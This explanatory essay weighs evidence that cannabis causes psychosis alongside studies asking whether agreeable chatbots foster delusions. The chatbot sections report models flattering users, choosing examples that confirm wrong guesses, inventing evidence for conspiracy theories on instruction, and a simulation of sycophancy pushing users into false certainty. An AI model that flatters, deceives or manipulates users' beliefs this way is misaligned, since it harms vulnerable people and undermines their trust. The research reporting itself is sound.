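D'Souza, Perry and colleagues (2004), in *The psychotomimetic effects of intravenous delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol in healthy individuals*, tested 22 healthy people who had used cannabis before. On three separate days, each person received 5 mg of THC, 2.5 mg of THC or a placebo intravenously, in random order. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was given on which day. Because the study compared each person with themselves on different days, neither inherited risk nor self-medication could explain a difference. THC produced symptoms like those of schizophrenia, along with distorted perception, anxiety and poorer memory.

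In *Psychiatric symptoms caused by cannabis constituents* (2020), Hindley, Beck and colleagues pooled 15 such studies with 331 healthy participants. They separated "positive" symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, from "negative" ones, such as blunted emotion. For the 2004 experiment, they used positive scores from 10 minutes after the injection and negative scores from 80 minutes after it. Across the studies, THC raised positive symptoms by 0.91 standard deviations and negative symptoms by 0.78, both large effects. The effects differed little between frequent cannabis users and other participants.

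Reactions varied a good deal around the average. In *Delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol increases striatal glutamate levels in healthy individuals*, 11 volunteers, or 69% of the sample, reacted clearly to the drug. Their psychotic symptoms rose by 5.9 points on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which an interviewer scores each symptom from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). The other volunteers' scores rose by 0.6 points.

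In *How Cannabis Causes Paranoia*, Freeman, Dunn and colleagues (2014) chose people somewhat closer to being patients. All 121 had had a paranoid thought in the past month, but none had a history of mental illness. Each received either a placebo or 1.5 mg of THC, roughly the amount in one strong joint. They then walked to a hospital canteen to buy something, and afterwards spent five minutes on a virtual-reality underground train. The other passengers were designed to be neutral, so any hostility the volunteers saw in them was imagined.

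THC increased paranoia on a combined score from six measures. It also caused anxiety, worry, low mood and odd sensations, which together accounted statistically for all of the extra paranoia. The drug seems to have made people feel strange and afraid, and some explained the feeling by suspecting others. A third group got THC after a five-minute talk about its effects, and they were no less paranoid. One of them said their usual sensitivity had "intensified totally because I'm full of cannabis". Feeling suspicious while recognizing that the drug is the reason is different from having a delusion.

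### Why schizophrenia stayed an open question

The experiments showed that THC can cause psychotic symptoms by itself, but the symptoms fade. Freeman and colleagues finished all their tests in an average of 83 minutes, while the drug was still active, and then sent the participants home.

According to *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5*, the American manual calls a reaction like this cannabis intoxication, not cannabis-induced psychosis. It typically lasts three to four hours and at most about a day, and the person still realises that the experiences are not real. The THC experiments could not show whether years of cannabis use lead to a lasting psychosis, just as the forgetfulness most people have after an evening of heavy drinking doesn't show whether years of drinking lead to dementia. No ethics committee would let researchers assign teenagers to smoke cannabis for a decade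 to find out.

The choice of volunteers also limited the experiments. Freeman and colleagues screened 1,792 people, and those they turned away included 281 with a history of mental illness and 100 with a close relative who had major mental illness. These precautions were sensible, but if cannabis causes schizophrenia only in predisposed people, they excluded many of the people at risk.

D'Souza's group gave THC to people with schizophrenia and found that they reacted like healthy volunteers, only more strongly. *Does cannabidiol reduce the adverse effects of cannabis in schizophrenia?* (2025) reports a trial in which patients took cannabis after either a placebo or cannabidiol, another compound in the plant. After the placebo, their positive symptoms rose by 2.9 points on the PANSS. Disorganised thinking accounted for about half of this rise, and delusions for only 0.3 points. So a single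 dose disturbed these patients' thinking much more than it strengthened their delusions. If cannabis does build up delusions, it probably takes longer than a few hours.

### What an agreeable chatbot does to beliefs

Experiments with chatbots are easier to set up. A researcher can give the same model two sets of hidden instructions, one of which tells it to be more agreeable, and randomly assign each person to talk to one version.

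In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everybody started with the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another example. For someone who had guessed "up by two", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would disconfirm it, though both fit the true rule.

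| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers at random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version set up to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not which examples to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice the share in the group whose chatbot had no special instructions. The harm therefore seems to have come mainly from the choice of examples, and a chatbot with a less warm tone could choose the same ones.

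The experiment took only about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the default version left people worse off than working alone. People who saw random examples were also more likely to leave before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the confidence figures less reliable.

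*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without a chatbot, and its result was more reassuring. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger or how much tax somebody owes. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated the style of ordinary consumer products, and the other had instructions to help people feel confident about their leaning.

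People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, after talking to the ordinary version of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected people to end up further apart, as they would if flattery pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but the other 38% apparently contained enough useful information to change some minds. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

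Half of the conversations used GPT-4o, the model in two of the four clinical cases described earlier, and the choice of model did not explain the result. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did, which supports this explanation.

The two experiments look contradictory mainly because they make different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that gave unbiased evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than an unbiased one and still better than none. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their own two chatbots, the more sycophantic one corrected people less, which agrees with the result of the number game. However, their participants had only just read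 about each decision and had little reason to defend their first thoughts, whereas someone who has spent weeks on a theory of the universe has more to lose by giving it up.

### Chatbots that argue for or against a conspiracy

Trials on conspiracy theories come somewhat closer to delusions, because they test false beliefs that participants already held. Several have found that chatbots weaken such beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 percentage points, while the control group's rose by about 1 point. The effect was nearly twice as large when participants thought they were debating a human. About 12% of those who knew it was a chatbot went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control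 group.

The chatbot weakened these beliefs because the researchers had told it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

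Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease about the same. Belief still rose because the chatbot could mislead people with true facts taken out of context. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a chatbot that resists instructions to promote falsehoods, though most models in the experiment followed them.

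These trials establish that a conversation can strengthen a false belief in many ordinary people, but the results differ from AI-associated delusions in two important ways. The chatbots promoted conspiracies because the researchers told them to, whereas a sycophantic chatbot goes along with the user's own ideas. The new beliefs were also easy to correct, while delusions persist despite contrary evidence. After a few minutes of a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the theories less than they had before the experiment, and the one who had been 99% sure went down to 10%.

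In the fourth experiment, people who had come to believe a theory more strongly were only slightly more willing to post in support of it on social media. In many of the clinical cases, the damage came from what people did, such as refusing medication or contacting politicians, and none of these trials measured anything comparable.

### How a rational user could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied what happens when a chatbot has no aim except to agree. They simulated a user who reasons perfectly, in the sense of changing her mind by exactly as much as the evidence seems to warrant. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out 50% sure of each. In the simulated world, they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

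1. The user states one of the two views. The surer she is of a view, the more often she states it, so at 70% confidence in "dangerous" she says it seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous".
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies is called *π*.
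4. The user updates her belief as if the reply had been impartial.

Evidence that points to "dangerous" is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (60%) as if they are safe (40%). Each reply with such evidence therefore multiplies her odds of "dangerous" by 1.5, and each reply that points to "safe" divides them by 1.5. One alarming reply raises her probability of "dangerous" from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69%, and five raise it to 88%. Once she has had twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

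Her reasoning goes wrong because she takes the replies for independent evidence when they partly repeat her own opinion. If *p* is her confidence in "dangerous", the chance that the next reply will support it is:

*π* × *p* + (1 − *π*) × 0.4

With an impartial chatbot, *π* is 0 and the chance is always 40%, so she almost always ends up believing the truth. If half of the replies are sycophantic, the chance starts at 45%, but it passes 50% once she is more than 60% sure of the false claim, and the replies then tend to push her further from the truth. Two replies supporting the false claim at the beginning are enough to make her that sure. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

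They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of *π*. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced that vaccines are dangerous. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user thought, also misled some users, but fewer.

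The paper then tests two remedies. The first is a chatbot that never makes anything up. It can still choose which facts to report, and the chance that at least one of its two pieces of evidence points to "dangerous" is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who voices that fear will therefore hear a true but alarming fact from a sycophantic chatbot 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial one. Spirals become less common but still occur. Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern in real people, whose belief in conspiracies still rose somewhat when the chatbot had to use accurate arguments.

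The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates *π* as the conversation goes on. This helps a lot, especially against extreme flattery, which she soon notices and learns to ignore. She remains at some risk when between 10% and 50% of the replies are sycophantic, because the chatbot is then informative often enough for her to keep listening. Some spirals still occur when the two remedies are combined. For a warned user, a chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that makes facts up, probably because its bias is harder to detect.

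A simulation like this can show that a spiral is possible, but not how often it happens to real people. Chandra and colleagues chose settings that seemed plausible rather than measuring them in people. A user who started out fairly sure that vaccines are safe would spiral less often, and presumably so would one who also talked to a doctor or a sister. "Cause" in the paper's title means that adding sycophancy increased the number of spirals in the model. The same caution applies to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which also simulated a user and a chatbot amplifying each other's beliefs.

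The simulated user is also not deluded in the usual sense, because she still responds to evidence. Twelve reassuring replies would bring her confidence back from 99% to 50%. The model may explain how a healthy person comes to hold a very odd belief, but it does not explain why some people keep the belief when everyone around them presents evidence against it.

### From a firmer opinion to a delusion

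If the effects of flattery build up over time, a longer experiment should show it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Every other day, participants discussed a personal matter with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no chatbot.

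With the sycophantic chatbot, people's certainty in their views stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and it was no higher than with the neutral chatbot. They were also no less humble about what they knew, and no more inclined to think themselves better than average. This is some evidence against a gradual build-up of conviction in ordinary users. But people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and they were a little less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70). This fits better with Torous's example of a patient who deteriorates by withdrawing from others, though the effect was small and people spent just as much time with others.

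The trial might have missed effects that build up over time because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) found that a long conversation can change how a model responds to delusional beliefs, making some models more dangerous and others safer. Participants also talked with the chatbot far less than people in known cases of harm. A typical chat in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment contained nine messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counted about 391,000 messages in the logs of 19 people, or about 20,000 per person.

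A bigger obstacle is that psychosis is rare. At the Danish rate of 30 new cases per 100,000 people per year, 1,364 people would have about 0.02 cases in three weeks. Even if a sycophantic chatbot made psychosis ten times as likely, a trial of this size would probably have no cases. The experiments measure average changes in ordinary people, and an average can stay the same even if one person in ten thousand becomes seriously ill. Conlon and Schwardmann's result should therefore be more reassuring about everyday decisions than about psychosis.

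By the same arithmetic, a trial would need about 65 people to fall ill to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. In the general population, that would mean following roughly 145,000 people for a year, half of them using each chatbot. In a group where 10% would fall ill within the year anyway, about 430 people would be enough.

### Which trials would be ethical

Researchers who give THC to people with schizophrenia knowingly worsen their symptoms for a while. Besides the cannabidiol trial, *Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol-Induced Dopamine Release as a Function of Psychosis Risk* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which patients inhaled THC. Ethics committees can accept this because the dose is small, a doctor is present and the drug wears off. Beliefs don't fade as predictably, but Costello and colleagues could justify strengthening people's belief in conspiracies because they corrected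 it straight afterwards and the correction worked. A correction might not work on someone close to developing psychosis, so a trial that tried to strengthen such a person's odd beliefs would be unethical.

A trial that tries to reduce the suspected harm is much easier to defend. Researchers could recruit people with early symptoms or a recent first episode of psychosis who already use a chatbot every day. Half would keep using their usual chatbot. The other half would get a version that does not endorse unusual beliefs, encourages sleep and never advises against prescribed medication. For several months, interviewers who did not know which version each person had would rate symptoms and record sleep and missed doses. Nobody would face a greater risk from a chatbot than they already do, and a clinician could step in if someone got worse.

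Such a trial would be fair to the people who keep the usual chatbot only if there is real doubt about whether the new one is better. There is doubt, partly because people might dislike the new one and go elsewhere. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so a moderate reduction might not drive people away. A patient whose chatbot disagrees with them might also stop mentioning the delusion.

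If the less sycophantic version led to milder symptoms, that would be good evidence that the usual design makes psychosis worse in vulnerable people, but it wouldn't do much to show whether chatbots start psychosis in healthy people. No trial of this kind appears to have been registered or published as of late 2026, although one may have gone unnoticed.

Chatbot companies could run much larger experiments. Software companies routinely give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a 10% reduction in that share, a test would need a little over two million users in each group. The two groups together would make up about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. A company may already have run such a test without publishing it.

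The weak point of a product test would be measurement, because the company would look for signs of psychosis in conversations that the design change would itself alter. If users with delusions stopped discussing them with a less agreeable chatbot, there would be fewer warning signs even if nobody was healthier. To avoid this, the company could ask some users for permission to link their assigned version to their medical records. In a country with a national psychiatric register, such as Denmark, 145,000 volunteers would be enough to find out whether one version leads to twice as many diagnoses as another.

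## Cohort studies and the self-medication question

To study the effects of years of cannabis use, researchers have followed teenagers who chose to use it and compared them with others who did not. In these cohort studies, they record people's habits and health while they are still well, then wait to see who falls ill. Participants don't have to recall their teenage drug use after years of illness, and the records show whether the use came before the diagnosis. However, the use may still have started during a prodrome, and much of the dispute over these studies is about whether it did.

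### The Swedish conscripts

Andréasson's group had followed the Swedish conscripts for 15 years. In 2002 Zammit and colleagues extended the follow-up to 27 years for 50,087 men, nearly all of them aged 18 to 20 when they reported for military training in 1969 and 1970. Each man had answered questions about drugs, family and behaviour and spoken to a psychologist, and those with psychiatric symptoms had also seen a psychiatrist. The researchers excluded 34 men who already had a psychosis, then searched the national hospital register and found that 362 of the others had been diagnosed with schizophrenia by 1996.

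Of the 731 men who had used cannabis more than 50 times, 28 developed schizophrenia. Of the 36,429 who had never used any drug, 215 did. The odds ratio is therefore:

(28 / 703) / (215 / 36,214) = 0.03983 / 0.00594 ≈ 6.7

The two groups also differed in other ways. Among men who had ever used cannabis, 27% had a psychiatric diagnosis at conscription, compared with 8% of those who had used no drugs. They were also more likely to have shown disturbed behaviour (31%, compared with 5%) and to have grown up in a city (43%, compared with 19%). Zammit and colleagues used a statistical model to compare heavy users with non-users who were similar in these respects and in IQ, smoking and social life. The odds ratio fell to 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.7 to 5.5.

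The recorded differences thus accounted for more than half of the excess risk. One IQ test and one interview measure a man's vulnerability only roughly, so better measurements might have lowered the figure further. But if cannabis had caused some of the psychiatric problems the men already had at conscription, adjusting for those problems would have removed part of the drug's real effect.

The study also reports a different figure that is also 6.7, the adjusted odds ratio for men who had used cannabis more than 50 times and had never taken another drug. Other drugs cannot explain this result, but the group had only 70 men, four of whom developed schizophrenia. The confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 21.7. If two of the four had stayed well, the group's unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 10.2 to 5.0.

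### Cases after five years

A conscript in the early stages of schizophrenia might have been smoking cannabis because he already felt unwell. Most men in that position would probably have been admitted to hospital within a few years, so Zammit and colleagues analysed the first five years separately.

| Diagnosis of schizophrenia | Any cannabis use: adjusted odds ratio | More than 50 times: adjusted odds ratio |
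|---|---|---|
| Within five years of conscription | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.7) | 4.7 (1.8 to 12.4) |
| More than five years after | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.8) | 2.5 (1.2 to 5.1) |

Zammit and colleagues concluded that self-medication was an unlikely explanation, because heavy users still had a raised risk after five years. They thought the association had weakened because many users had since given up cannabis. They had data on drug use only up to conscription, so they had to keep counting these men as users.

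A sceptic could argue that early symptoms explain the association, because it was strongest in the years when men with a prodrome at conscription would have been diagnosed. The later odds ratio of 1.2 for men who had ever used cannabis could be chance, and the 2.5 for heavy users comes from 15 cases. But the same pattern would appear if cannabis brought schizophrenia forward. A man who would have fallen ill at 27 might fall ill at 21 instead, adding a case to the first five years and removing one from the later period.

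The figures on giving up drugs are just as ambiguous. Among men who had started using drugs before 1969, 64% of those who never developed schizophrenia had stopped by the time they were conscripted, compared with 31% of those who did. Stopping may have protected the men who quit, or early symptoms may have kept the men who later developed schizophrenia using drugs.

The five-year test makes it less likely that a prodrome explains the whole association for heavy users, but it cannot rule out an inherited vulnerability, which would still be there ten or twenty years later.

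### Symptoms at age 11

The Dunedin study in New Zealand recorded psychotic symptoms in childhood, before the participants had started using cannabis. *Cannabis use in adolescence and risk for adult psychosis* (Arseneault, Cannon and colleagues, 2002) covers 759 participants born in 1972 and 1973. At age 11, 94 of them reported weak psychotic symptoms and 12 reported strong ones. The participants answered questions about drugs at 15 and 18. At 26, interviewers assessed them for schizophreniform disorder, which has the symptoms of schizophrenia but need not last as long.

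Of the 29 people who had used cannabis at least three times by age 15, three had the disorder at 26, compared with 22 of the other 730. The early users' odds of having the disorder were 4.50 times those of people who had hardly used cannabis by 18. After the researchers controlled for symptoms at age 11, this ratio fell to 3.12, with a confidence interval (0.73 to 13.29) that included no effect.

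Reviewers explain this drop differently. *Gone to Pot* treats it as a sign of possible reverse causation, while *Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* (2020) attributes the loss of statistical significance to the small numbers. Both may be right. The odds ratio itself fell by almost a third because the early users had had more symptoms as children, but even before adjustment the result depended on only three cases. If one of the three had stayed well, the unadjusted odds ratio relative to the rest of the cohort would have fallen from 3.7 to 2.4.

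The results for symptoms are firmer, since everyone had a symptom score and only 25 people had the disorder. At 26, early users scored 6.9 points higher than the comparison group on a scale from 0 to 58. Controlling for symptoms at 11 lowered the difference only to 6.6, so those symptoms explain very little of it. Earlier symptoms might explain more if the researchers had also asked about them at 13 or 14, since a child whose symptoms began then would have counted as symptom-free.

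Some later cohort studies measured symptoms closer to the time of cannabis use. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* (2021) describes a birth cohort of 6,534 people in which cannabis use at 15 or 16 predicted a diagnosis of psychosis by age 30. The link remained after researchers adjusted for prodromal symptoms at the start of the study, other substance use and parental psychosis.

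The *Prospective cohort study of cannabis use, predisposition for psychosis, and psychotic symptoms* (2004) followed 2,437 people aged 14 to 24 in Munich. According to *Should Burden of Disease Estimates Include Cannabis Use as a Risk Factor for Psychosis?* (2009), cannabis users who reported psychotic symptoms at the start were much more likely than their peers to have them four years later. This would fit a component cause that mainly affects predisposed people, but people with early symptoms are more likely to have later ones even if they don't use cannabis.

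### Do symptoms lead to cannabis use?

*Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* reports that in the Christchurch cohort of 1,265 New Zealand children, psychotic symptoms made later cannabis use less likely. If people used cannabis to relieve these symptoms, we would expect their use to increase after the symptoms did. However, the measure of symptoms was imperfect. *Gone to Pot* notes that it consisted of ten items from a general checklist, some of which overlap with personality traits.

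In *Concurrent and Sustained Cumulative Effects of Adolescent Marijuana Use on Subclinical Psychotic Symptoms* (2016), Bechtold, Hipwell and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing each of 1,009 Pittsburgh boys with himself over time. Every year from age 13 to 18, the boys reported how often they used cannabis and whether they had any of five mild symptoms, such as hearing things nobody else could hear. With each additional year of at least weekly use, a boy's expected number of later symptoms rose by 21%, and his odds of paranoia more than doubled. The increase persisted even through a year without cannabis. A rise in symptoms did not make weekly use more likely, and there was some sign that it made weekly use less likely.

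The study measured paranoia with a single item about feeling that other people are "out to get you". A boy who regularly buys an illegal drug may have good reason to feel that way. But that doesn't easily explain why the increase in paranoia lasted after boys stopped using cannabis, or why hallucinations also increased.

HealthDay (2018) reported on another study of adolescents in which cannabis use predicted more psychotic symptoms 12 months later at every age tested. Symptoms predicted later cannabis use only between the ages of 15 and 16.

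Other cohorts do support self-medication. *The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* describes one in which symptoms at 13 predicted cannabis use at 16 and 19, and cannabis use at 16 predicted symptoms at 19. *Psychosis Spectrum Symptoms Before and After Adolescent Cannabis Use Initiation* (Osborne, Barch and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,858 American children from about age 10 to 15. Those who used cannabis at some point had more symptoms than those who never did. Their symptoms, and the distress from them, also increased in the period before they first tried the drug. The evidence of an increase afterwards was mixed.

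The results from Pittsburgh and from Osborne's group conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different kinds of cannabis use. Osborne and colleagues studied first use, mostly by children too young to have used cannabis heavily for long. Bechtold and colleagues studied weekly use over several years. Symptoms might lead a teenager to try cannabis but not to use it every week, and weekly use might cause symptoms that a few joints do not. Behavioral Health Business' *New study reveals factors behind increased psychosis in adolescent cannabis users* (2024) reports that Osborne's group also thought more frequent use might increase symptoms.

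*Minimizing policy-biased appraisals of the evidence on cannabis and psychosis* (2023) gives two further arguments against self-medication. The first is that people with psychosis give the same reasons for using cannabis as everyone else, mainly that it feels good and their friends do it. The second is that those who keep using it after treatment have more relapses and symptoms than those who stop. The first argument is reasonable, though someone in a prodrome may not recognise they are treating a symptom. The second is weaker, because people can take something for relief and end up worse, as many do when they drink to get to sleep.

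People might instead be medicating ordinary anxiety or low mood. The Dutch cohort study *Bidirectional relationships between cannabis use, anxiety and depressive symptoms* (2023) tested this and found that cannabis use explained only 1.0% of the link between anxiety and later psychotic experiences, and 1.4% of the link for depression. Anxiety, however, explained 17% of the link between cannabis use and later psychotic experiences, and depression 37%. This fits the experiment by Freeman and colleagues, in which THC appeared to produce paranoia largely by making people anxious and lowering their mood.

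Self-medication probably explains why some teenagers start using cannabis, but it does not seem to explain most of the link between regular use and later psychosis.

### Two recent cohorts

Newer studies have used health records to observe many more cases. *Age-dependent association of cannabis use with risk of psychotic disorder* (McDonald, Kurdyak and colleagues, 2024) linked survey answers from 11,363 people in Ontario, aged 12 to 24, with up to nine years of their later health records. It excluded anyone who had received care for a psychotic disorder in the six years before the survey. It reports hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which users and non-users fall ill at a given age.

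Between the ages of 12 and 19, cannabis users developed psychotic disorders at 11.2 times the rate of non-users (4.6 to 27.3). From 20 to 33, the ratio was 1.3, which could be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues think the adolescent brain may be especially vulnerable, and they suggest that stronger cannabis may have contributed to the high figure. They also point out that psychosis tends to go untreated for longer in adolescents, so some of the teenagers may already have been ill when they answered the survey. The ratio would also be very high before 20 and close to 1 afterwards if cannabis made the illness start earlier.

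The Ontario researchers then looked at the people they had excluded. Those who had received care for psychosis before the survey were 1.41 times as likely as others to report cannabis use. This suggests some reverse causation, although some of them may have been using cannabis before they became ill.

*Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders* (Young-Wolff, Cortez and colleagues, 2026) studied 463,396 northern California patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider. At routine check-ups between the ages of 13 and 17, each patient answered a confidential question about cannabis use in the past year. Over an average of 3.7 years, 4,105 received a first diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The hazard ratio for cannabis users was 2.19, with a narrow confidence interval of 1.97 to 2.42. It was 1.92 after adjustment for other earlier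 psychiatric diagnoses, and 1.99 among teenagers who had no such diagnoses.

Even with a sample this large, the order of events is uncertain. Patients were diagnosed an average of two years after they first reported using cannabis, and a prodrome can last that long. Young-Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have been using cannabis to treat early symptoms that no doctor had noticed yet.

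They also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. A factor that multiplied the risk of psychosis by 3.79 and was 3.79 times as common among cannabis users as among others would be enough. If a factor were more strongly linked to psychosis, its frequency could differ less between the two groups. In Dunedin, for example, children with strong psychotic symptoms at 11 had 16 times the odds of later illness. By the same method, a factor that strong would have to be only about 2.4 times as common among cannabis users. The Ontario figure of 1.41 suggests that the real difference is smaller, so early symptoms alone would probably explain only part of the association, though several hidden factors together might explain all of it.

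### The shared-vulnerability argument

*Minimizing policy-biased appraisals* treats shared risk factors as a stronger alternative explanation than self-medication. Charles Ksir and Carl Hart, who study drugs and behaviour, argued for this explanation in another review, *Cannabis and Psychosis*, in 2016. They concluded that cannabis does not in itself cause a psychotic disorder.

Ksir and Hart note that American cannabis users first try the drug at 16 on average, while men with schizophrenia typically fall ill in their early twenties. So someone who uses cannabis and develops schizophrenia will usually have used cannabis first, even if neither affects the other. They propose that genes, problems before birth and other early influences make some people prone to both psychosis and drug use. Early, heavy cannabis use would then be a warning sign of schizophrenia. The most vulnerable people would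 tend to use the most cannabis, so the risk would rise with the amount used even if the drug didn't contribute to it.

They support this by showing that the link with psychosis is not unique to cannabis. In one comparison of 9,131 people with severe psychotic illness and 10,311 without, the odds ratio was 3.47 for cannabis use, 3.96 for heavy drinking and 5.11 for daily smoking. In another study, of 370 people at high risk of psychosis, cannabis abuse predicted who became psychotic, but not once researchers took alcohol into account. The Californian results partly fit the argument too, because cannabis users also developed bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety more often.

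However, the comparison of 19,442 people measured substance use in patients who were already ill, some of whom may have started smoking or drinking because of the illness. Studies that recorded drug use before the illness found a link more specific to cannabis. Among the Swedish conscripts, the odds ratio for stimulants such as amphetamine fell from 3.8 to 1.5 after adjustment for other differences, and to 1.1 after further adjustment for cannabis use. Adjusting for stimulant use did not change the link with cannabis. In Dunedin, other drug use did not predict schizophrenia outcomes after the researchers accounted for cannabis use. If a general tendency to take drugs were the whole explanation, the other drugs should have predicted psychosis too.

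The Pittsburgh study, published a few months after Ksir and Hart's review, gives a more direct answer. Bechtold and colleagues compared each boy with himself at different ages, which removed every difference between the boys that stayed constant over time, including differences nobody had measured. For example, a boy has the same genes and early childhood at 14 and at 17, so these cannot directly explain why he has more symptoms after two years of weekly cannabis use than before.

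But a vulnerability can also develop with age. The same genes might lead a boy to start smoking cannabis at 15 and to become suspicious at 17. Ksir and Hart describe something like this, with problems emerging at different stages of development. Comparing a boy with himself at different ages does not rule it out, and the rise in symptoms that Osborne and colleagues saw before first use also fits it. To test this explanation, researchers have to compare people with similar inherited risks, as studies of siblings and genetic scores try to do.

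### A survey of chatbot users

Cannabis use that precedes psychosis is weak evidence that cannabis caused it, and the same sequence with chatbots will be weaker evidence still, because nearly all young people now use them. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of the 952 whose answers they kept, 89% had used generative AI. With use this common, almost every first psychosis in this age group will come after chatbot use, whatever caused the psychosis.

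Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis. Buck and Maheux classed the 28% with the highest distress scores as being at elevated risk. These people were no more likely than the rest to have ever used a chatbot, but those who had used one did so differently.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
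| Use it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (could be chance) |
| See it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| See it as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Agree that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

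The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot separate an effect of chatbot use from reverse causation or confounding, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge. The last row of the table is especially hard to interpret because people who already felt persecuted may have raised the subject themselves.

McDonald and colleagues put the lifetime risk of a psychotic disorder at 2.3% to 3.5%, so most of the 28% in the elevated-risk group will never have one. Some participants may also have agreed with whatever they read, which would create a correlation between any two unusual answers. But the two groups were equally likely to describe AI as a sexual partner, so this tendency is unlikely to explain all the differences between them.

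The survey is still useful for planning a cohort, because it indicates how large an association would appear if chatbots were harmless. Of the people who used chatbots several times a day, 53 of 113 (47%) were at elevated risk, compared with 188 of 732 (26%) of the less frequent users. Suppose that people at elevated risk are five times as likely as others to become psychotic, and that chatbots make no difference. The risk among frequent users, divided by the risk among the rest, would then be:

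(0.47 × 5 + 0.53) / (0.26 × 5 + 0.74) ≈ 1.4

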